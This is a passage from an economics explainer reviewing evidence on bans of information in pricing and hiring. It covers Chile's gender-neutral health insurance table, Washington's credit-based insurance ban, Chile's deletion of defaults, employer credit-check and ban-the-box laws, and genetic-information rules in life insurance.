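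Figueroa's figures for women under 45 are not directly comparable with these, but the simulation's other results imply that women's share of policyholders of all ages would rise from about 37% to 48%. The observed effect is roughly a quarter of that forecast. The actual numbers of male and female policyholders differ from the forecast even more than the shares do.

| | Implied by the forecast | Change from 2019 to 2024 |
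|---|---|---|
| Women with private policies | +18% | −12% |
| Men with private policies | −25% | −25% |
| All policyholders | −9% | −20% |

The model predicted that women would join, but they left, and their share rose because men left faster. Men left as the model predicted, but this is weak support for it because other events were driving both sexes out of the private system.

One of these was the pandemic, when people lost jobs and income. It probably doesn't explain the rise in women's share, because women's share of employment fell in 2020.

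The courts caused a larger disruption. The new table at first applied only to new plans, so a woman with an older plan kept her old price unless she switched. Policyholders complained about this, as Ponce (2024) explains in *Ficha Técnica*. In November 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the table should have applied to every contract since April 2020 and that insurers had to refund what they had overcharged. A May 2024 law put the ruling into statute, and all contracts moved to the table that September. The regulator lists the rulings, the laws that followed and the pandemic among the likely reasons people left the private system. About two-thirds of the fall in private cover came in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 alone, 13.4% of policyholders left the private system and only 2.8% joined.

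These departures are hard to classify because the dispute was about how far the ban reached. They may be part of the harm the ban did compared with having no ban, but if the alternative was a ban whose coverage was clear from the start, the harm came from how officials introduced it.

The delay also means the figures up to 2024 mostly measure the effects of a partial ban. Among policyholders aged 40 to 55 without dependants, the gap between women's and men's average premiums shrank by about 20 points between December 2023 and December 2024, when the table was extended to the older plans. This gave women who had been paying the old prices more reason to keep their plans, so women's share could still move towards the forecast.

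Some evidence on how much cover women bought comes from the share of medical bills that plans paid. At the insurers open to everyone, this share fell slightly for women, from 65.6% in 2020 to 64.8% in 2024, and further for men, from 71.7% to 68.7%. The gap therefore narrowed from 6.1 points to 3.9. Sánchez suggests that the single table let women afford plans as generous as men's, but the gap narrowed only because the share paid for men fell. The starting year was also unusual, since people used less routine care during the pandemic.

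The predicted 32% rise in premiums is the hardest part of the forecast to test. In Figueroa's model, insurers raise prices until they recover their profits, but real Isapres could not do so freely. According to the Superintendencia de Salud's *6 Isapres podrán alzar el precio base de los planes de Salud* (2025), they could raise the base prices of existing plans by at most 3.7% that year, and the law postponed even those increases until September (Superintendencia de Salud, 2026). Insurers could therefore have accepted lower profits or reduced the quality of their plans instead of raising premiums as much as the model predicts.

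## What happened when insurers and lenders lost credit information?

A legal dispute over a ban on credit information in the US state of Washington helped researchers, unlike the dispute over Chile's gender ban, which made that ban's effects harder to measure. Insurers in Washington had to stop using credit information in June 2021 and could start again in October, so economists could watch prices move in both directions. Chile also provides detailed evidence on lending, because a 2012 law hid the defaults of about 2.8 million people from lenders.

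### What a credit-based insurance score predicts

In 1993, the scoring company FICO introduced credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims rather than loan defaults. They were common throughout the insurance industry by 2005, according to *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026).

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, studied the use of credit scores in car insurance in 2007. Blonz and colleagues cite its finding that pricing by credit changes what each customer pays but not the total. The FTC also reported that 26% of black consumers had scores in the lowest tenth, according to the Seattle television station KIRO 7. If scores were unrelated to race, that figure would be about 10%.

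It is not obvious why someone who misses card payments should cost a home insurer more. Blonz and colleagues divide the expected cost into three parts:

expected claims = P(damage) × average damage × P(owner files a claim after damage)

Their evidence points mainly to the third part. From 2018 to 2022, people in ZIP codes with lower average credit scores filed claims more often, although their average claim was smaller. An owner with no savings may have to claim for a burst pipe that a richer neighbour would pay for. Disaster risk did not explain why people with poor credit paid more. Neglected maintenance is also an unlikely cause, because the price difference was nearly as large for homes less than 15 years old. But this evidence is indirect, because ZIP code averages do not show which residents filed the claims.

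California, Maryland and Massachusetts ban the use of credit scores in pricing home insurance (Consumer Federation of America, *Penalized*, 2025). California, Hawaii and Massachusetts ban it for car insurance. Most other state laws on credit only stop insurers from refusing or cancelling a policy solely because of it. Washington's 2002 law is one of these weaker laws, though it also keeps some items, such as medical debt, out of the scores (Washington State Legislature).

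### Washington's ban and the courts

In March 2021, Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency rule that barred insurers from using credit history to price car, home and renters' insurance. It applied to policies that began or renewed from 20 June 2021 and was supposed to last until three years after the pandemic emergency ended.

Kreidler had long called credit scoring unfair, but the legal case for the rule was about accuracy. The CARES Act, a federal pandemic relief law, required lenders that had agreed to postpone payments to report many of those borrowers as up to date. Kreidler argued that this made credit histories unreliable, and that a surge of bad marks would follow when the protections ended. If scores had stopped predicting claims, banning them would have done little harm. But Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Concise Explanatory Statement;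 Responsiveness Summary; Rule Development Process; and Implementation Plan* (2022) put the burden of proof on the insurers, on the grounds that nobody could assume the scores still worked as before without data showing that they did.

Commenters suggested a narrower rule requiring insurers to ignore any credit entry marked as a pandemic accommodation. The office rejected this because borrowers whose lenders had offered no accommodation would still be penalised. It conceded that people with good credit would pay more under the ban, but argued that without the ban, people not covered by the federal protections would be subsidising those who were.

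To comply, insurers replaced the credit part of their pricing formula with a "neutral factor", a single number chosen to keep their total premiums unchanged. Suppose four customers would each pay $1,000 before the insurer considers credit. Three have good credit, which multiplies their premium by 0.8, and one has poor credit, which multiplies it by 1.6. The insurer collects $4,000. A neutral factor of 1 keeps that total the same, and everyone pays $1,000. Each customer with good credit now pays $200 more, and the customer with poor credit pays $600 less.

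Insurers' trade associations sued, but on 23 April 2021 a judge refused to halt the rule. All 128 companies that used credit history filed new rates. On 8 October, a court ruled that Kreidler had not justified using emergency powers. He adopted the ban again through the normal procedure in February 2022, but a court suspended it before it took effect.

In the final ruling in August 2022, Judge Indu Thomas found that the rule was not arbitrary and did protect residents from discrimination, according to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022). But the judge also found that a commissioner could not ban something a state statute specifically allowed. Kreidler did not appeal, and insurers could go back to using credit.

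Insurers in Washington can still use credit information in 2026. A later commissioner, Patty Kuderer, proposed a study of how credit-based pricing affects different groups and what could replace it. The bill failed, but the legislature funded the study through the state budget, as Recamara reports in *Kuderer pushes forward on insurance reforms amid legislative hurdles*. The legislature has since moved the study's deadline from 1 November 2026 to 1 June 2027, according to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner.

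### An even split or a million increases?

Before the ban took effect, Kreidler expected about as many policyholders to pay more as to pay less (PropertyCasualty360, 2021). The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, one of the trade groups that sued, warned of double-digit increases for people whose risk had not changed (Carrier Management, 2021). By October, an industry statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Commissioner’s Credit Scoring Ban* (2021) said the rule had raised premiums for more than a million residents and hurt older people most.

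Kreidler's forecast and the industry's figure could both be right, because the industry's figure includes only customers whose premiums would rise. If the rule changed 2.5 million premiums and half of them rose, 1.25 million customers would pay more and just as many would pay less.

Kreidler's forecast had a different weakness. The neutral factor makes premium increases and decreases equal in total dollars, but not in the number of people affected. In the four-customer example, three people pay more so that one can pay much less. *Premium Changes Due to Emergency Rule* (2021), from the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner, gives figures for three unnamed insurers that suggest something similar happened in practice. At Company A, expected home premiums fell by 35% for customers with the lowest scores and rose by 20% for those with the highest. At Company B, premiums fell for 36%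 of policies and rose for about 65% (the published figures are rounded), with most increases under $100.

At Company C, premiums rose by an average of $80 for about 61% of policies and fell by an average of $124 for the other 39%, so the increases and decreases nearly cancel out. The formula guarantees this balance for an insurer's existing customers, so it doesn't show that the ban left total premiums unchanged in practice. Total premiums could still have changed if customers switched insurers or if insurers filed further revisions, which the rule allowed.

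Kreidler later asked insurers what changes customers had seen at renewal. Only 12 companies, with 5.2% of the affected market, supplied the information, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Commissioner Adopts 3-Year Credit Scoring Ban, Proposes Transparency Rule* (2022). That is too little data to check the claim of a million increases or the claim about older people.

Supporters of the ban also cited figures that do not measure its effect. KIRO 7 reported a consumer group's data showing that Washington drivers with poor credit and a perfect driving record could pay up to 79% more for minimum coverage than drivers with excellent credit. A ban would not save the drivers with poor credit the whole difference, because the price without credit information would fall between the two old prices. The 79% was also a maximum, so most of them faced a smaller difference.

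### What happened to home insurance premiums

Blonz and colleagues measured the ban's effect on homeowners with mortgages. They used records of the insurance premiums that mortgage companies pay on borrowers' behalf and each borrower's credit score when the loan began. They divided borrowers into five groups by score and followed the premiums on each Washington mortgage from one renewal to the next between 2018 and early 2024. Following the same mortgage removes the effect of fixed differences between homes and owners. Most policies renew once a year, so chance largely determined whether a homeowner's renewal fell just before or just after the ban began.

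Before the ban, premiums in the five groups moved in parallel. Relative to the middle group, premiums under the ban fell by about $175 a year for the group with the lowest scores and rose by about $100 for the group with the highest. Among policies that renewed in October 2021, the link between score and premium was about 70% weaker than before. The old pattern had returned by September 2022. This reversal is strong evidence that the ban caused the change, because any other cause would have had to start and stop at nearly the same times as the ban.

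The ban also changed the middle group's premiums, so the study cannot show whether the average premium rose or fell. A comparison of men and women after the gender ban has the same limitation.

Blonz and colleagues conclude that insurers could not easily reproduce credit-based prices with other variables. Washington's ban is a weak test of that conclusion because insurers had less than four months under it to refit their pricing formulas. Proxies gain extra weight only when an insurer refits the formula. Replacing credit with a neutral factor does not change the rest of the formula, much as Pope and Sydnor's method sets a banned variable to its average. With more time, insurers might have recovered more of the lost information.

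The ban had no clear effect on how much cover homeowners bought, the excess they chose or whether they kept up with their mortgage. But lenders usually require borrowers to have insurance, so these homeowners could not easily drop it. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, only about 30% of policies renewed between 20 June and 8 October. The study is good evidence that the ban transferred money between homeowners in the short run, but it does not show whether a longer ban would have caused adverse selection, especially among renters, who can go without insurance more easily.

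### Why comparing states says little

Bans in other states have lasted much longer, but comparing premiums there with premiums elsewhere doesn't isolate the effect of the bans. Suppose the average home premium is $1,200 in a state with a ban and $1,800 in a state without one. The second state's premiums may be higher because it has more hailstorms or higher building costs. The ban could have raised the first state's average from $1,150 to $1,200 and still appear to have lowered it.

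The states with bans also differ from other states in the rest of their insurance regulation. California's premiums are low for a state with so much wildfire risk, and Blonz and colleagues point out that state regulation can push premiums above or below the level expected from the risk. California, Maryland and Massachusetts introduced their bans in the early 2000s, but the data begin in 2015, so they include no premiums from before the bans for comparison.

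A better method is to compare the premium gap between low-score and high-score customers within each state, because anything that affects all of a state's customers equally cancels out. Where insurers could use credit, homeowners in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid $382 a year more than those in the highest fifth, for similar cover and disaster risk. In the three states with bans, the gap was $170.

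That is 56% smaller, but some of the reduction may come from other rules that happen to help people with poor credit, such as limits on how insurers use past claims. The Washington result makes it more plausible that the bans caused much of the reduction, because the difference there shrank by a similar proportion within months and then came back.

### Chile's deleted defaults

Lenders can respond to missing information by refusing a loan, lending less or charging more. In February 2012, Chile passed a law that barred credit bureaus from reporting any defaults recorded up to December 2011 for people whose defaults totalled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). The law covered 21% of adults. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through the banking regulator, but they could no longer tell people who had defaulted only on store cards or utility bills from people with no defaults.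 The deletion happened once, and credit bureaus reported new defaults as usual.

*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of everyone who borrowed from a Chilean bank. In a simple comparison, borrowing by people with defaults rose 46% after the deletion relative to borrowing by people without defaults. This does not show whether total lending rose or fell, because people with defaults could have borrowed more, everyone else could have borrowed less, or both.

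To separate the gains from the losses, Liberman and colleagues first trained a machine-learning model to predict each person's chance of defaulting on a bank loan, once with the deleted records and once without them. Without the records, the predicted chance of default rose for 61% of people, fell for most of the others, and stayed the same for some, mainly those with large bank debts.

This last group served as the control in a difference-in-differences analysis. To check how borrowing usually changed, Liberman and colleagues also sorted borrowers from earlier six-month periods into the same three groups, as if a deletion had happened then. The groups' borrowing moved in parallel in those earlier periods but diverged after the real deletion.

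| Group | Change in predicted default | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Looked safer without the records | −29% | +11.8% |
| Looked riskier without the records | +22% | −6.4% |
| Both groups together | – | −3.5% |

Total borrowing fell, even though the gains were larger in percentage terms, because people who looked riskier did most of the borrowing. The three figures imply that their share was about 84%. Liberman and colleagues put the net fall at about $40 million over six months, which works out to roughly $60 million less borrowing by that group and $20 million more by the other.

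These estimates assume that the deletion did not affect the control group, which could be wrong if banks became more cautious with everyone. Liberman and colleagues tested this assumption on people in the control group who had defaults close to the 2.5 million peso limit. Only those just below the limit had their records deleted, but borrowing changed by similar amounts in both groups. This supports the assumption, although the test could not detect a general tightening of credit, because that would affect people on both sides of the limit.

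### Who paid for the deletion

Most of the people hurt by the deletion had not defaulted but otherwise resembled people who had. Their clean records no longer set them apart from defaulters with similar finances. These borrowers were poorer than average and took out smaller loans. Borrowing also fell by a larger percentage among people on lower incomes.

The typical interest rate on small consumer loans rose from 26% to about 31% after the deletion and reached almost 35% within a year, while rates on large loans did not change. These rates are weaker evidence than the borrowing figures because they are market averages. If the people taking out small loans had changed, the typical rate could have risen even if lenders charged no individual more.

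Some of the missing loans might have gone to people who could not repay them, so a fall in lending is not necessarily an efficiency loss. Liberman and colleagues used a model of adverse selection to estimate the value lost to borrowers and lenders. If lenders set interest rates to cover their average costs, the deletion increased the loss from adverse selection by 66%. The size of the loss varied with lenders' assumed profit margins, but the model showed a loss across a wide range of them. The estimate leaves out benefits outside the credit market. For example, a clean record may help someone find work, and the chance of a fresh start is a kind of insurance against bad luck.

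Seth Zimmerman, who co-wrote the study, concludes in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help". In Chile, this was true of poorer borrowers without defaults, but the people whose defaults disappeared could borrow more. It was not true of homeowners in Washington, where premiums for people with low scores fell relative to everyone else's. The results may differ partly because Washington's rule specified exactly how insurers had to replace the missing variable, while Chile's law let lenders decide how much to lend and at what price.

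A later deletion in the United States had effects like those in Chile. In 2017, credit bureaus removed court judgments over unpaid debts and other public records, except bankruptcies, from consumers' credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that after a year, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their credit card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from parts of the market where the records had been common to parts where they had been rare.

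## What happened when employers were barred from checking credit or criminal records?

Credit bureaus also sell their reports to employers, who use them to judge whether applicants are honest and reliable. Legislators in several US states restricted this practice because they believed that people with bad credit could not get a job, and without a job could not repair their credit. Such restrictions could have the same problem as the deletion of defaults in Chile, which helped people with bad records but hurt people who merely resembled them.

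### Staggered dates and exempt jobs

*The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans* (Cortés, Glover and Tasci, 2017) reports that eleven states had bans on employer credit checks by 2017, ten years after Washington passed the first, and that these bans covered about 26.5% of the US labour force. New York State followed on 18 April 2026 with a law that nearly copies New York City's 2015 ban, according to Paul Hastings' *New York State Bans Use of Consumer Credit History for Employment Purposes*.

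The bans exempt some jobs, usually ones in which a worker could embezzle money, defraud customers or misuse personal data. New York's exemptions include police work, jobs that need a security clearance, high-trust financial posts and jobs with regular access to trade secrets (Lewandoski 2026, *New York*).

Because states adopted bans at different times, economists can compare a state that has just adopted one with states that have not. They can also compare covered jobs with exempt jobs in the same state. A recession that hits just as a ban begins should reduce hiring in both, so a fall in hiring for covered jobs relative to exempt ones is better evidence that the ban was responsible. Economists can then subtract the same relative change in states without a ban, a method called triple difference.

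In *“No More Credit Score”: Employer Credit Check Bans and Signal Substitution*, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag found that the bans reduced employers' checks through Equifax, one of the three big credit bureaus, by only 7% to 11%. The data are noisy and come from a single bureau, and some employers were exempt, but such a small drop makes very large effects on employment harder to believe.

### How hiding credit reports can hurt black applicants

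Supporters expected the bans to help black applicants especially. Ballance and colleagues use a simple model to show how the opposite could happen. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose expected quality is at least 50. It estimates an applicant's quality by averaging what the credit report indicates with what it believes about the applicant's racial group. Using race this way is illegal but hard to detect. The employer believes that white applicants average 55 and black applicants 45.

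A black applicant with a report score of 60 gets a combined score of 52.5 and the job. Without the report, the employer uses only the 45 and rejects the same person. A white applicant with a report score of 40 gets a combined score of 47.5 and is rejected, but without the report scores 55 and gets the job. The ban therefore moves a job from a black applicant with good credit to a white applicant with bad credit.

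Employers who can't see credit reports still have other screening tools, such as interviews and CVs. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, show that removing information typically hurts the groups for whom it was most precise relative to those other tools. They estimate that the errors in tools such as interviews have a standard deviation about 60% higher for black job-seekers than for white ones. Black applicants therefore have more to lose when employers stop seeing credit reports.

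### Who found work more easily

Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, followed unemployed people in a national survey from 2008 to 2013. The survey did not include credit reports, so they counted people as financially distressed if they reported that their household had failed to meet its essential expenses in the past year. This measure is imperfect but reasonable. In a separate survey, 57% of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills reported subprime credit scores, compared with 19% of everyone else.

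Before the bans, 21.5% of distressed job-seekers in the states that adopted them found work within three months, compared with 27.2% of other job-seekers. The bans raised the distressed group's job-finding rate by about 28%, enough to close that gap. For a distressed job-seeker unemployed for the average length of time, this means finding a job about seven weeks sooner.

The gain appeared only among people whose last job was in a covered occupation, which supports the view that the bans caused it. But people without financial distress also found work 20% to 40% faster if their last job was exempt, although the bans did not directly affect them. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that distressed job-seekers moved towards covered jobs, leaving less competition for exempt ones.

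Friedberg and colleagues found almost no change in the job-finding rate of non-distressed job-seekers as a whole, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of roughly 9%. A fall that large would have cancelled out the distressed group's gain, because there were about two and a half times as many non-distressed job-seekers.

Ballance and colleagues reached a similar result with administrative records of where people live and work. They focused on census tracts (small neighbourhoods) with an average credit score below 620, the usual threshold for subprime. After a state banned employer credit checks, employment among residents of these tracts rose by 3.7% to 7.5% relative to other tracts in the state and to low-score tracts elsewhere.

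Low-score neighbourhoods in those states might have been recovering faster from the recession anyway. To test this, Ballance and colleagues looked at tracts whose residents worked in more than one state. People from low-score tracts became more likely to work in the state with the ban, even after adjusting for changes in their tract's total employment. The researchers also assigned imaginary bans to states that had none, and 6% to 8% of these had a larger estimated effect than the real bans. The result is therefore less certain than its standard errors suggest. Because it is for neighbourhoods rather than individuals, it also does not show that the residents who found work were the ones with bad credit.

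### Who lost out

The bans did not raise total employment, so the jobs gained in low-score neighbourhoods would probably have gone to other people otherwise. Ballance and colleagues found that employment fell in tracts with average credit scores between 630 and 650, relative to tracts with good credit.

Employers also began to ask for other evidence of ability, much as insurers give more weight to proxies when they lose a variable. In a database of 74 million online job ads, the share that required a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points in low-score cities after a ban, relative to the rest of the state. The average experience required rose by about three months. Judging by neighbourhood averages, fewer black applicants have a degree than have a fair credit score, so this substitution could hurt them. In census survey data, black workers' unemployment rate rose by about 1 percentage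 point after a ban, relative to other workers in the same state.

Bartik and Nelson found larger harm. The abstract of their 2016 draft, reproduced in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, reported that the bans lowered job-finding rates among black people by 7 to 16 log points. The published version reports a fall of 3 percentage points. These figures can be consistent because a log point is roughly 1% of the original rate. If 20% of black job-seekers normally found work in a given month, a fall of 16 log points would reduce that to 17%, a fall of 3 percentage points.

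The published version also found that black people hired under a ban were 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. This suggests that employers were choosing less suitable people or putting suitable people in the wrong jobs.

### Fewer job ads

Cortés and colleagues changed their main result twice. The abstract of the first version, in 2016, reported that unemployment had risen faster in states with bans. The main finding of the October 2017 revision was that job vacancies, counted from online ads, had fallen by 9.5% to 12.4%. That estimate came from comparing counties in states with bans to counties elsewhere, so it could reflect other differences between them. The recession had hit the states with bans harder, and at one point their unemployment rate was nearly 2 percentage points higher than that of other states.

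Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2019), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, used a triple difference instead, comparing covered occupations with exempt ones in the same county and with the same occupations nationally. The estimated fall was now 5.5%, and it was the same in the version published in 2022.

The new figure is better evidence of cause, but it does not measure the fall in total vacancies. Suppose a county has 100 ads for covered jobs and 100 for exempt jobs, and a ban moves three ads from the covered group to the exempt group. The county now has 97 covered ads and 103 exempt ones, a difference of six, but the total is still 200. Cortés and colleagues found no significant change in exempt jobs when they compared neighbouring counties across state borders, which suggests that most of the 5.5% was a fall in covered jobs.

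Vacancies fell more in counties where more residents had subprime credit, and in occupations that do not usually require a degree. The larger fall in those occupations may explain part of the rise in degree requirements. If employers post fewer ads for jobs that need no degree, the share of ads that require one rises even if no employer raises its standards. Ballance and colleagues' figures imply that this share rose from about 23% to 28%. Cortés and colleagues estimate that vacancies in occupations below degree level fell by about 14%, which alone would raise the share from 23% to nearly 26%.

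### Which results conflict?

| Study | Outcome | Estimated effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Friedberg and colleagues | Job-finding rate of people in financial distress | +28% |
| Ballance and colleagues | Employment in neighbourhoods with low credit scores | +3.7% to +7.5% |
| Bartik and Nelson | Job-finding rate of black job-seekers | −3 percentage points |
| Cortés and colleagues | Vacancies in covered jobs relative to exempt jobs | −5.5% |

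The main estimates are compatible because a ban can help people in financial distress and still hurt black workers on average, if black applicants with good credit lose more than those with bad credit gain. Friedberg and colleagues could not test this reliably because their survey included few black job-seekers in states with bans.

Vacancies can also fall without reducing employment if employers fill a larger share of the jobs they advertise. Cortés and colleagues found no significant change in the unemployment rate, which is harder to reconcile with their earlier estimate that all vacancies fell by 9.5% to 12.4%.

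The studies disagree about whether employers lost useful information. Bartik and Nelson found a rise in job losses, which suggests that they did. But Friedberg and colleagues found that financially distressed people hired under a ban kept their jobs longer than those hired without one. The two studies looked at different groups, but if bad credit predicted bad performance, the harm should have been clearest among people with bad credit. The answer greatly affects a ban's economic cost. If credit reports don't predict performance, a ban mostly transfers jobs from some applicants to others. If they do, it also reduces efficiency by making hiring decisions worse.

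Friedberg and colleagues' main result also conflicts with a study by the economist Will Dobbie and co-authors, who found that the first four bans had no significant effect on annual employment among people who had filed for bankruptcy. Friedberg and colleagues reproduced this finding. They suggest that annual data are too coarse to show people finding work a few weeks sooner, and that employers care less about an old bankruptcy than about recent unpaid debts.

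### The problem with staggered dates

Economists later found that the standard regression for studying laws that states adopt at different times can give the wrong answer. It adjusts for fixed differences between states and for national changes over time, then attributes the remaining change to the law. States that already have a ban partly serve as controls for states that adopt one later. This works if a ban's effect stays the same after it begins, but not if the effect grows.

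Suppose State A adopts a ban in 2010 that leaves a group's employment 1 percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been in 2010, 2 points lower in 2011 and 4 points lower in 2012. State B adopts a ban in 2012 that immediately lowers employment by 1 point. Between 2011 and 2012, employment falls by 2 points in State A and by 1 point in State B. Using State A as the control makes State B's ban appear to have raised employment by 1 point.

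Newer methods avoid this by comparing each state that adopts the law only with states that do not have it at the time. The error may be small for credit checks, because most states never banned them and so provide valid controls. Cortés and colleagues also found that the drop in vacancies appeared within two quarters of a ban and later settled close to their average estimate, which is roughly the pattern the standard method requires. However, Ballance and colleagues' 2016 draft predates the newer methods, and its estimates for black workers could change if those methods were used.

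### Ban-the-box laws

Findings about a similar policy, "ban-the-box" laws, have changed considerably under reanalysis. These laws, named after the tick-box on application forms, stop employers from asking about criminal records until later in the hiring process. By 2021, 37 states and 150 cities and counties had some version (Kaestner and Wang, 2024, *Ban-the-Box Laws*). Many apply only to public employers.

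*The unintended consequences of “ban the box”* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) describes a field experiment in which Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent thousands of job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York before and after the laws took effect. They assigned each applicant's race and criminal record at random, using names to suggest race.

Before ban-the-box laws, white applicants got slightly more callbacks than black applicants. Afterwards, the gap was six times as large. Employers seemed to assume that white applicants had no record. The callback rate for black applicants was between the earlier rates for those with and without records, so black men with records got more callbacks than before, while those without got fewer. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* adds that employers appeared to overestimate racial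 differences in conviction rates.

This is strong evidence that employers use race as a substitute for a hidden record, because the researchers controlled everything on the applications. But fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews, so the experiment could not measure who would have been hired. Employers could still check records before making a final offer.

Doleac and Hansen measured employment among men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey. After a ban-the-box law, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) among black men and by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, though the estimate for Hispanic men was only marginally significant.

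### What the reanalyses changed

Kaestner and Wang found the same 3.4-point fall for black men in 2004 to 2014 (standard error 1.9). But for 2014 to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers, they found a rise of 2.5 points (standard error 2.0). Over the whole period, they estimated a fall of about 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

They also doubted that the early effect was real. Most laws before 2014 covered only public employers, and only about 5% of the young black men in the sample worked for state or local government. If the laws affected only those jobs, a 3.4-point fall in employment would mean the laws eliminated about two-thirds of them. The early result came mainly from laws covering only state employees, which appeared to lower employment by 10 points even though only about 2% of the sample held state jobs. The effect disappeared in places with many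 state workers, where it should have been largest.

Private employers might also have changed their hiring, so the effect could be larger. The stronger labour market after 2014 could explain why the harm faded, since Doleac and Hansen found less harm when unemployment was low. Kaestner and Wang's method is not fully reliable either. They tested whether the laws affected disability, on which the laws should have no effect, and 10 of 45 estimates were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about two. They also did not fully correct for staggered adoption, because their sample was too small.

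Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded some laws. This hardly changed the CPS estimates. Doleac and Hansen had also reported similar but smaller effects in the much larger American Community Survey (ACS), which were significant for the years after its employment questions changed in 2008. With the corrected data, the ACS no longer showed a significant effect on employment.

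The two surveys now differ by more than chance would explain, and Burton and Wasser could not attribute the gap to differences in the people surveyed or in how they were weighted. The larger survey should have been able to detect an effect close to the CPS estimate. Their reanalysis therefore shows that the finding does not hold across datasets, but it does not show which survey is right. It also does not contradict Agan and Starr's result, because employers can call back fewer black applicants without reducing black employment, for example if those applicants find jobs elsewhere.

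In a student thesis, *Outside the Box*, Gravelle (2023) used one of the newer methods for studying laws adopted at different times and found that black and Hispanic workers' shares of new hires rose in most industries. The gains for black workers often faded, and the few losses occurred in customer-facing industries that are easy to enter.

Studies also offer little evidence that the laws achieved their main aim of helping people with criminal records get jobs. Kaestner and Wang review three studies of people with records. One found that employment fell in Massachusetts, one found no effect in Seattle, and one found that more people with convictions held public-sector jobs. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, used applicant data from one large employer and found no change in job offers to people with records.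 They suggest that employers may rely more on other criteria correlated with a record.

Friedberg and colleagues think credit-check bans did more than ban-the-box laws for the people they were meant to help, because the bans keep the information from employers permanently, whereas ban-the-box laws only delay it. The evidence of harm to black workers is also more consistent across surveys for credit-check bans than for ban-the-box laws. Bartik and Nelson found that credit-check bans hurt black workers in the Current Population Survey, and Ballance and colleagues found the same in the American Community Survey, where the estimated harm from ban-the-box laws disappeared.

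## What have genetic-information laws done to insurance?

The main economic worry about laws that stop insurers from using genetic tests is that someone who hides a test result from a life insurer can buy as much cover as they can afford. The risk to an employer is more limited, because an applicant who hides a criminal record still gets only one job. Forecasts of the harm from the genetic-testing laws range from almost nothing to a 50% rise in premiums.

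### What the laws cover

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 probably has little separate effect on health premiums in the individual and small-firm markets, because federal community rating now applies there too. The Act does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Some other governments restrict insurers' use of genetic information for these products.

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to demand a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract. Offenders face up to C$1 million in fines and five years in prison. Lombardo (2018), in *The Impact of Genetic Testing on Life Insurance Mortality*, reports that insurers and actuaries asked for an exception for life insurance but did not get one. In 2020, Florida became the first US state to extend its ban from health insurance to life, disability and long-term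 care insurance. Britain still relies largely on a voluntary code, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage*.

The newest ban is Australia's, which took effect on 8 October 2026 and carries penalties of up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, 2026). Since 2019, an industry moratorium had let insurers ask for test results only from people seeking large amounts of cover, such as more than A$500,000 of life insurance. The new law removes these thresholds and also bars insurers from encouraging customers to take a test (Regulation Tomorrow, *Protecting genetic information is no joke*, 2026).

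| Rule | Insurance covered | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | Health | Life, disability and long-term care insurance |
| Canada, 2017 | All kinds | None for large policies |
| Florida, 2020 | Life, disability and long-term care | Diagnosed conditions |
| UK code | Life, critical illness and income protection | Huntington disease tests, for life cover above £500,000 |
| Australia, 2026 | Life, including disability and critical illness | Results that customers volunteer and that do not count against them |

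The Canadian, British and Australian rules still let insurers ask about diagnosed diseases and family history. These questions greatly limit what applicants can hide, because many people with a dangerous gene have a parent who became ill from it. In Australia, a diagnosis counts as ordinary medical information even if a genetic test led to it.

### Why a rare gene barely moves the average premium

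Suppose that £100,000 of life cover costs an insurer £200 a year in expected claims for most people and £2,000 for people with a certain gene. One person in 10,000 has the gene and knows it. If a ban makes the insurer charge everyone the same, the price for everyone else rises by about

p × k × (r − 1)

where p is the share of people who know they carry the gene, k is how many times as much cover they hold as other people, and r is how many times as high their risk is. If carriers hold five times as much cover, the rise is 0.0001 × 5 × 9, or 0.45%. The price goes from £200 to £200.90.

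For each £100,000 of cover, a gene carrier saves about £1,800 and everyone else pays 90p more. If 5% of low-risk people leave for each extra £100, as in the earlier example, fewer than one in 2,000 would leave over 90p. Adverse selection among gene carriers is very strong, but they hold too little of the total cover to raise the price much. If one person in 100 knew they had such a gene, the price would rise by more than 40%.

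The Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024) made a similar calculation for Huntington disease, a fatal brain disorder that everyone with the mutation develops if they live long enough. About 8.4 people in 100,000 have the disease, so officials expected 21 applicants with it among 250,000 insurance decisions a year. At most 3% of cases occur without a known family history, so at most 0.63 applicants a year could hide their risk. If each bought twice the median amount of life cover, insurers would pay out about A$900,000, or A$3.60 per decision.

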